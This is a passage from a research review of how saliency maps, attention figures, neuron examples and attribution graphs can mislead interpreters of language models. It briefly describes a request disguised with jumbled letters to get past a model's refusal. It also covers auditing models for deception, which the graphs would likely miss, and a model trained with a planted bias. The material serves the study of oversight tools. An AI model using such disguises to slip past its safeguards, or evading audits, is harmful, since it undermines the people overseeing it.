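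Randomizing a layer doesn't always change the network much, either. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They accept that a map should change when the model does, but argue that researchers should use the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

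Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the checks on text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that the conclusions for images did not directly transfer, so the image results can't be assumed to hold for language models.

Researchers still run the checks, with these limits in mind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses them as one diagnostic among several, and reports that maps from the SplitLRP method stayed almost identical after the network's last three feed-forward layers were randomized. Results can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map scored 0.963 on a common similarity measure when compared before and after randomization, but the top tenth of its image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close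 to the 0.10 expected by chance.

*Feature salience* (2026) calls for re-examining studies that reported good results for interpretability methods on scans of brain lesions. Lesions tend to stand out in these scans, so a method that simply favors conspicuous areas will seem to have found what the model used.

On balance, the guided backpropagation map comes closest to being technically wrong, at least when used to explain why a network chose one label for an ordinary photograph. It may still show which parts of the image the early layers respond to. Integrated gradients produced sound scores, but the standard drawing left out information that readers needed.

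### Attention weights drawn as lines

Attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each word, are positive and add up to 1 for each result. Researchers display them as a heatmap over the text or as two columns of words joined by lines, with heavier lines for larger weights. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates both formats. The line version is a node-link diagram, so it looks much more like an attribution graph than a saliency map does.

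Many papers presented attention as a way to see a model's reasoning. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, and displayed the weights as heatmaps. The paper is therefore indirect evidence about transformers and about attention drawn as lines, though the question of what the weights mean is similar.

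In Jain and Wallace's main example, a model correctly judged a film review to be negative, and the heatmap highlighted the word "waste". Readers would naturally think "waste" had led to the verdict. Jain and Wallace then found a different set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction.

This can happen because of how the model combines its words. In simplified form, the prediction is

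ŷ = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … )

where α is the attention weight at each position, s is how strongly the model's internal state at that position favors a positive verdict, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was". Giving "waste" 90% of the weight and "was" 10% produces a prediction of 0.01, and so does the reverse. The state at "was" can be so negative because a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole review into every position. The heatmap puts the word "was" on a state that contains much more than that word.

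Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 on classification tasks. They often found weights that were close to the maximum possible difference. Shuffling the original weights also often had little effect. Changing the weights had more effect when the model detected diabetes in hospital records, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

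They also compared each word's attention weight with its gradient. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, versus about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately. They acknowledged that the gradient isn't a perfect standard and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. They had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide one explanation even if it was not the only one.

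They proposed four tests. The first checked whether a task needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. On news topics, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the news dataset was of little use for studying attention. On diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. Attention varied considerably for patients without diabetes.

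In the third test, they trained complete models to match the originals' predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the fourth test, they gave various sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context, to find out whether the weights contained useful information.

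| Source of the weights | F1 on diabetes | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights generally helped the simple model much more than the alternatives did, so they weren't arbitrary. On a task about types of anemia, however, the alternatives worked just as well.

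The two sides meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one, which identifies the words responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers want only a plausible one, which makes sense to a reader but may not match what the model did. They conceded that their own results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". A plausible explanation isn't enough to support a causal claim about a model, so Jain and Wallace had the stronger case on this report's question.

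*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested that researchers who want to know which input words mattered could use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose, instead of attention. Given the trouble with saliency maps, this would mostly replace one problem with another. According to the 2023 survey, the debate over attention was unlikely to end soon.

More recent work often builds explanations from attention and then tests them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized an image model's attention layers and found that its maps degraded, as they should. The results in *qZACH-ViT* were more mixed. One attention-based map hardly changed by two similarity measures, but the ranking of its patches changed, and the paper treats that method's good scores on other tests with caution.

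The attention figures accurately showed weights that the model used, but readers inferred too much from them. A weight measures only how much the model takes from a position, not what that position contains or what effect it has later. An arrow in an attribution graph accounts for all three, which addresses part of Jain and Wallace's objection, at least within the local replacement model.

Neither side tested readers, so the dispute offers no direct evidence that lines or heatmaps led people to believe that weight means responsibility. They could just as easily have got that idea from a table. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did run experiments with people, using only tasks on which attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They did not find that attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the model or reliance on it. This is some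 evidence that such pictures are not persuasive in themselves.

### One neuron, several meanings

The third figure is a list of the sentences that most activate a unit in a language model. If the sentences share a theme, researchers conclude that the unit represents that theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice by changing the text the sentences were drawn from. They examined the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. That layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers.

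In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings were unrelated, even though the model was the same throughout.

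The researchers then studied 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were highly activating or chosen at random. Some sets came from a neuron and others from a random direction, meaning an arbitrary combination of the 768 numbers.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
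|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear theme in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that theme. Annotated neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

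Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related sentences. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different collection supplies a different cluster. Unusual sentences also contribute. Among the Quora questions, the most distant 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about Snoop Dogg was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

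Some directions did have a consistent relationship to language. The researchers checked whether individual words became steadily more common or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% across all four, a small share but far above chance. Some labels may therefore be right, but examples from one collection can't establish which.

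The term "interpretability illusion" was later disputed when applied to another method, which changes a model's activity along chosen directions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov et al.'s definition could count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. The labels for neuron 221 remain in doubt despite this objection, because they failed on ordinary text from another source.

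The lists were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat a description of one collection as a description of the neuron. This study also separates the effect of the display from that of the method better than the others do, because the annotators saw random sentences in the same format. They found far fewer patterns there, so most of the effect came from selecting the top examples. The reader also had an effect, since about a third of the individual judgments of random sets reported a pattern, and some annotators reported patterns much more readily than others. The annotators were evidently members of the research team, so this is rare evidence about how specialists read such material, although they didn't rate their confidence.

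Many features in attribution graphs get their names from the same kind of list. A transcoder feature may keep its meaning across different texts better than a neuron in BERT, but a consistent list from one collection of texts wouldn't show this. The finished graph makes the problem harder to notice because it replaces the list with a word or two. Someone who sees only "Texas" in a box can't tell what text the label came from, or whether anyone tested the feature on other kinds of text.

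## What attribution graphs leave out, by their makers' account

Outside critics exposed most of the problems with saliency maps and attention figures. The Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs described many of the method's weaknesses themselves, in the same 2025 papers that presented it. These researchers are among the most experienced readers of the graphs, so the papers can serve as a case report on expert users. The papers describe what the researchers saw in particular graphs, what they guessed when a graph didn't show the answer, and which guesses they tested. The researchers didn't measure their own confidence. They also naturally wanted the method to succeed, so the failures they report are more convincing than the successes.

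### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. The graph shows several paths running in parallel, rather than the method children learn of adding the ones digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens. One path handles only the final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature labeled "_6 + _9", which supports answers ending in 5. The other paths estimate the sum with varying precision and lead to features for sums around 92. The paths combine near the output to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

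Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in an addition table. A short argument explains why the graph needs this step. Before the threshold applies, the input to a feature is the sum of one contribution from each number, so

f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)

where f is that input. A feature that responded to every pair of numbers adding up to 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive (taking the threshold as zero). At least one term on the right would then be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1+3 or 2+4. Neurons in the original model have the same limitation, so the original model probably needs an intermediate step as well.

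To test the graph, the researchers multiplied the activity of one supernode at a time by −1 in the original model. Doing this to the "_6" features weakened the whole final-digit path but left the features for the size of the sum mostly intact. Doing it to the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but did not affect the final-digit path. This supports the graph's main point, that the model computes the size and the final digit separately.

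The model's outputs are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into them. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had added the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Under that rule, suppressing the "_9" features should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results. If they had published only the first, many readers would probably have accepted the rule. Both outputs kept the 9 in the tens place, as they should if the paths are separate.

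A better test of the lookup feature comes from text that contains no addition problem. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues found the same "_6 + _9" feature active in an academic citation, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the new feature's label implies.

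Even this graph may not fully explain how the model adds. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues note that Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Graphs of the same task show lookup tables and no helix, so someone who had seen only the graph would have had no reason to suspect one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, and that the features give high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method.

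### Missing attention

Because the researchers freeze attention patterns, a graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this gap mattered little, and say that in many other cases it made the graphs "essentially useless".

One of their examples is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has arrows from "Sally" in the prompt to features that promote saying "Sally", and from those features to the output. So the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, which anyone could have guessed from the prompt. The arrows are correct, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the model repeats the last name it has seen. That explanation fits this prompt, where Sally is the only name, but it would probably fail if the text mentioned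 a neighbor called Tom between "Sally" and the second "Aunt".

Researchers already knew how models much simpler than this one complete such text. Those models have induction heads, attention components that attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy it. At the second "Aunt", they copy the word that came after the first "Aunt". Older methods could reveal this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a step backward in this respect.

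The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this to a feature active on the words after "(B)", with another path directly from the letter "B". It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. On its own, the graph would also fit a model that tends to pick the second option. The researchers had to search by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They proposed that the model attends to whichever option these features mark as correct, but said their account involved a lot of conjecture.

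Attention can also distort graphs that otherwise look successful. In the acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, since the model has to take into account that the N is already there. If they are right, a reader would be wrong to conclude from the graph that "National" barely matters.

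### Putting attention into the graph

Four months later, some of the same researchers returned to these prompts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made use of the fact that an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, scores each pair of positions by a simple multiplication:

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ · W · x(k)

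Here x(q) is the residual stream at the position the model is working on, x(k) is the residual stream at a position it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the researchers can expand the product into one term for every pair of features. If two features have activities of 2 and 3, and W gives the pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow, so a reader can trace an arrow to the heads behind it and then to the feature pairs that directed those heads' attention.

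For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward had high scores for names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the scoring in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical aunt names. For the war question, the relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context required a multiple-choice answer. This confirmed an important part of the earlier guess, but the team still couldn't determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

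A third case is the clearest example of experts starting with a plausible explanation that the evidence didn't support. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads responded when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

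The ordinary arrows would have done little to reveal this. In both versions of the question, features on the word "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, and no obvious difference explained why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The two versions differed in which heads carried the information. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to those heads alone, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A diagram with a box for "banana color" between the question and the answer would have been more intuitive, but apparently wrong.

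The team built the new method's graphs from sparse autoencoders to keep the number of routes through attention manageable. As a result, effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an arrow may hold for an even narrower range of inputs. The method also explains the attention score for only one position at a time, although attention depends on competition among positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered another word's score, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

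*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, replacing attention layers with a sparse imitation called Lorsa, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. The triangles that Lin and colleagues added to the public graphs for Qwen3-1.7B are Lorsa components. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can select one to see which pairs of features contributed most to its attending from one position to another. This fills the gap that the Sally graph exposed, but readers now depend on two trained imitations of the model instead of one.

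*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* works from the original model rather than an imitation. Its method, ACC++, uses a single run of the model to extract the signals that cause a head to attend to a position. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention components do nothing. On ten pruned graphs, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the retrained one to account for 90% of the attention behind an arrow. The retrained model's explanations are simpler, but they describe that model rather than the original.

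Graphs with frozen attention remain in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, draws its conclusions partly from graphs of this kind.

### Dark matter

Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" to describe the activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce, which the graphs represent as error nodes. The researchers could usually find an interesting mechanism despite these nodes.

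In one case, someone asks Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with jumbled letters and random capitals, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the point where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. The model may have deciphered the request and recognized it as harmful, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling, which is common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, and a simplified diagram that leaves out the error nodes could make the first look established.

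The researchers weren't surprised, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data. This limits the graphs most on strange prompts, which are often the ones people want explained. The problem extends beyond disguised requests. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are "in many cases" too common for them to trace the important circuits.

A summary score can make the problem look smaller than it is. Completeness, described earlier, gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders,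 the figures were 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs have similar completeness, but in the second, most of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The scores diverge because errors accumulate along a path. If features supplied 85% of the input at every step, only about 61% of the influence would travel three steps without passing through an error node (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). A long chain of arrows is therefore less reliable than any single arrow in it.

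*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model and then drew graphs using a transcoder trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes this to error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer represent. The mismatch was deliberate, so ordinary graphs should be less affected. But the result shows that a transcoder can miss what changed in a model while completeness, one of the usual quality scores, barely moves.

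Graphs built with newer transcoders leave out somewhat less. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reported that its transcoder scored best of four designs over 100 prompts. With the same number of active features, it beat a per-layer design by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness.

### Features that stayed off

Graphs normally include only active features, which keeps them to a manageable size. Sometimes, though, a model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it stayed off.

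In the companion paper's example, the prompt is "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" Batkin is an invented person, and Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, features labeled "can't answer" promote the apology. These features appear to be on by default whenever a person asks the assistant a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

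By default, the Jordan graph would omit any "can't answer" features that were completely off. Readers would see Jordan features leading to basketball and could reasonably take this as the whole explanation. They might then expect the model to guess a sport for Michael Batkin, since nothing in the graph shows that it needs a signal of familiarity before it will answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts and examining features that were active in at least one of them. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also needed unusually strong interventions, and took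 this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Comparing prompts works if the researcher thinks of the right second prompt. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, although there are tens of millions to choose from. Researchers value the graphs because they can explore them without a hypothesis, but they need one to investigate inactive features. A graph explains why the model did one thing but not why it didn't do another, and the joint review still lists this as an open problem.

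### How much the perturbation checks prove

In each of these cases, the researchers could test their guesses on the original model. These tests vary in how much they prove, but they are the main reason to believe an explanation drawn from a graph, because two different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

Some of the predicted effects are almost certain to appear. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, which activates feature C, which promotes a word. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B follows from the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the arrow between them. If they suppress A and B weakens, they have confirmed that arrow "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The effects on C and on the word are more informative. In the Dallas experiment, suppressing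 "Dallas" weakened "Texas", but this may be weaker evidence than it looks, depending on the layers involved. The change in the model's answer is better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues regard outputs as the most important check.

The researchers also made choices that favored clear results. They usually perturbed whole supernodes and checked whether other supernodes went up or down, so the tests give little evidence about individual features or the exact strength of an arrow. They tried different ranges of layers, typically used the one with the largest effect, and adjusted the strength of the perturbation as well. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" supernode had little effect on the output, but multiplying its activity by −5 did have an effect, so they used that instead. They had reason to, since that supernode contained a single feature and acted only indirectly. Still,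 being free to choose the layers and strength gave them several chances to find a predicted effect.

An intervention can also change a model's answer without revealing the answer's main cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a specially trained version of the model that recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. They expected this to come from features representing the biases that the training had instilled. In the graph, the path from those features was weak, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from general recipe features. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". From the intervention alone, the researchers could easily have concluded that the bias features were mainly responsible.

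The methods paper's experiments kept attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so neither could show whether suppressing a feature would have redirected the model's attention. When Kamath and colleagues later altered some attention heads and left the rest free to respond, other heads appeared to compensate. With the other heads frozen, the researchers needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. An experiment with frozen attention can therefore make a mechanism seem more decisive than it is in the intact model.

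Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader checks that didn't require choosing an explanation to test first. In one, they turned off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs distinguish strong influences from weak ones, but the check doesn't test whether they distinguish excitation from suppression, because the calculation ignores signs. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct effects that were nearly guaranteed.

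In the other check, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders, which give better completeness scores, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. So a more complete graph doesn't necessarily predict the original model's behavior better.

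Ameisen and colleagues accept that this seems at odds with how well their case studies turned out. They respond that they use graphs to find specific hypotheses, which they then test, and that the effects they predicted usually appeared. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with a lot of room for improvement. That seems about right. The tests support the claim that the model handles size and final digits separately when it adds, but they provide much less support for treating every arrow in the addition graph as an established step.

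Lindsey and colleagues add that they named the features and formed the supernodes before they saw the perturbation results. This prevented them from adjusting the labels to fit the results, but it didn't limit their choice of layers and strengths for the perturbations. They also say that they didn't register their hypotheses in advance or compare methods blind, so their belief that the graphs revealed things they wouldn't have guessed is a subjective judgment.

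### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't define satisfying insight, and the figure reflects how often experts felt they had learned something. Given what Rozenblit and Keil found about people's sense of understanding, a satisfying graph could still be wrong, and the estimate doesn't measure how many are.

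The published examples come from the successful cases. If a team tried 40 prompts and found ten satisfying graphs, a reader who saw only those ten might assume that the method nearly always works. Lindsey and colleagues warn against this assumption and call their own examples a biased sample. They defend the examples as existence proofs, because one well-tested case is enough to show that a model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, even if many other prompts gave no satisfying graph. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

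Selection may also favor graphs whose steps make sense to researchers, because researchers are more likely to be satisfied with them. A model's real computation may not make sense to them. One of the medical examples in the companion paper is an exception. The model suggests asking a tired, breathless patient about chest pain, which would help a doctor distinguish between two heart conditions. The graph includes features for both conditions, which would fit a doctor's reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues say they can't tell from the graph whether the model reasons that way.

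Published diagrams omit much of even the successful graphs. Ameisen and colleagues call the published accounts "simplified stories of even the limited understanding" that the graphs capture. They left out parts they considered necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about math, and for this reason chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the finished diagrams explain. The completeness scores apply to the larger graphs behind the diagrams, and nobody has a comparable score for the few boxes that most readers see.

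The incomplete coverage matters most to someone who uses a graph to check whether a model is safe. An auditor can investigate any signs of deception that appear in the graph, but learns little if none appear, because Lindsey and colleagues think there is a "very significant likelihood" that the current method would miss the relevant computation.

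## Who names the nodes, and whether the names hold

An auditor who searches an attribution graph for signs of deception mostly reads the labels on its nodes. People or other language models write these labels, which are not part of the model being studied. A wrong label can make a causal explanation wrong even if every arrow is correct.

### How researchers choose names

To name a feature, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the passages that activated it and the tokens it made more or less likely. Features that respond to one word are common in early layers, and features that promote one word, such as "say Austin", are common in late layers. Both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers might also look at what they connected to in the graph. This can help, but it also makes the graph look more sensible. If someone calls a node "Texas" partly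 because it has an arrow to "say Austin", the arrow is bound to seem reasonable.

The same researchers then grouped features into supernodes, sometimes because the features responded to similar text and sometimes because they had similar effects on the output or similar connections, depending on which similarity mattered for the claim. The three "digital" features they merged for the acronym might belong in separate supernodes if the prompt depended on capitalization. The researchers tried to make sure that the features in a supernode promoted each other and pushed later nodes in the same direction, which anyone can check against the graph's data.

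Some features fit their group's name poorly. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues made a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities. One of its features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They included it because part of what it represents was relevant to this prompt. That choice is defensible, but readers can't tell from the box that the feature is there. The team didn't measure how coherent its groups were and left readers to judge, which they can do in the interactive version but not from a figure in a PDF.

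### Names that failed a check

Ameisen and colleagues could check their names for addition features unusually well because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activated each feature. They found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when naming these features from text examples alone. For instance, they had thought the "_6 + _9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples.

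Both names fit a problem like 36 + 59. They differ on 27 + 48, where the sum ends in 5 but the final digits are 7 and 8. With the wrong name, the graph would also seem to go straight from the two numbers to the last digit of the answer, and readers would miss the intermediate lookup step.

The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or just appeared to do so because those numbers were common in the dataset. They expect these problems to be worse for a behavior like refusal, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can list every possible input.

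In another test, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder got larger. So "say during" is too broad a name for any one of these features. Two diagrams could each have a box called "say during" with different features inside, and a reader comparing them would naturally assume that the model had used the same part twice. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand probably loses information and makes it harder to study whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

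The passages can also mislead, because a unit may be responding to text well before the highlighted word. *ADAG* tested neurons from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Transcoder features may behave differently, but researchers name them from similar evidence.

### Whether a name fits the examples

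Annotating graphs by hand is slow. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do it for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. The model first described each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promoted or suppressed. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and finally merged or dropped some groups.

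The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2 (2B) that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. They had one language model write a description of every group, then gave a second model two kinds of question. In the first, the model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions matched a feature in the group. In the second, it was given ten passages and had to pick the five that activated the group's features.

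| Who made the groups | Picked the right feature | Picked the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 50% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The first column probably exaggerates the difference, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by matching descriptions and the judge was given the same task. People may group features for other reasons, such as shared connections. The wrong options also came from features the annotator had left out, and people left out far more, so some of those options could have fitted the human groups quite well. The automatic and human groups did about equally well on passages. In both tests, the language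 model replaced the names people had written with its own descriptions, so the comparison evaluates the groupings but not whether the human names were right.

The same paper gives good reason not to trust these scores too much. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, hoping to see the separate paths for final digits and rough size that earlier work had reported. Of 1,885 supernodes, only 12 had names describing a step of arithmetic. About two-thirds were named for surface details such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the others for saying a number. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. Gemma may not add the way Claude does, so the missing steps may not all be annotation errors. But the researchers infer that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not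 whether it reveals anything about the mechanism.

GPT-5 mini's instructions also told it what kind of story to look for. They included the prompt and the studied model's top predictions, and asked for a "cohesive" graph that highlighted the prompt's main meaning. GPT-5 mini was to keep distinctions that explained why the model chose its output, and to drop groups with no clear connection to the reasoning. Each group was supposed to feel connected to at least one other, but GPT-5 mini was not given the arrows between features, so any such connection came from the meanings of the words. This is a sensible way to make a readable diagram, but it can also make the model's reasoning look tidier than it was, much as a background story led students to find the expected number of groups in a social network.

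The choice of units also affects the names. When Patel and colleagues built graphs from the model's ordinary neurons, GPT-5 mini put only 22% of them into groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", only the transcoder graph had a box for Vermont. Someone who saw only that graph would probably conclude that the model worked out the state before the capital, but the neuron graph for the same model and prompt shows no such step.

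### Scoring a description by prediction

*ADAG* tries to give names a firmer basis by measuring what each unit responds to and what it does on the prompts under study. Its attribution profile for a unit has two parts:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to token j = m × ∂z(j)/∂m

In these equations, m is the unit's activity, x(i) is the vector for an input token, and z(j) is the score of a possible next token. The symbol ∂ denotes the effect of a very small change, so the first line estimates how much an input token contributed to the unit's activity, and the second estimates how much the unit contributed to the score of a possible next token.

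The system groups units that are similar in both respects. It scores each pair of units by the harmonic mean of their input similarity a and output similarity c, 2ac/(a + c), treating negative similarities as zero. Two units with input similarity 0.9 and output similarity 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This keeps the system from grouping units that respond to the same words but have different effects. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

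One language model, the explainer, then writes a description of a group. A second language model, the simulator, uses the description to predict the group's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. So a description counts as correct here if it lets another language model predict the measurements.

ADAG tested this on eight groups that researchers had picked by hand for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same examples shown to the explainer, a language model. For inputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the explainer's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the explainer's 0.812.

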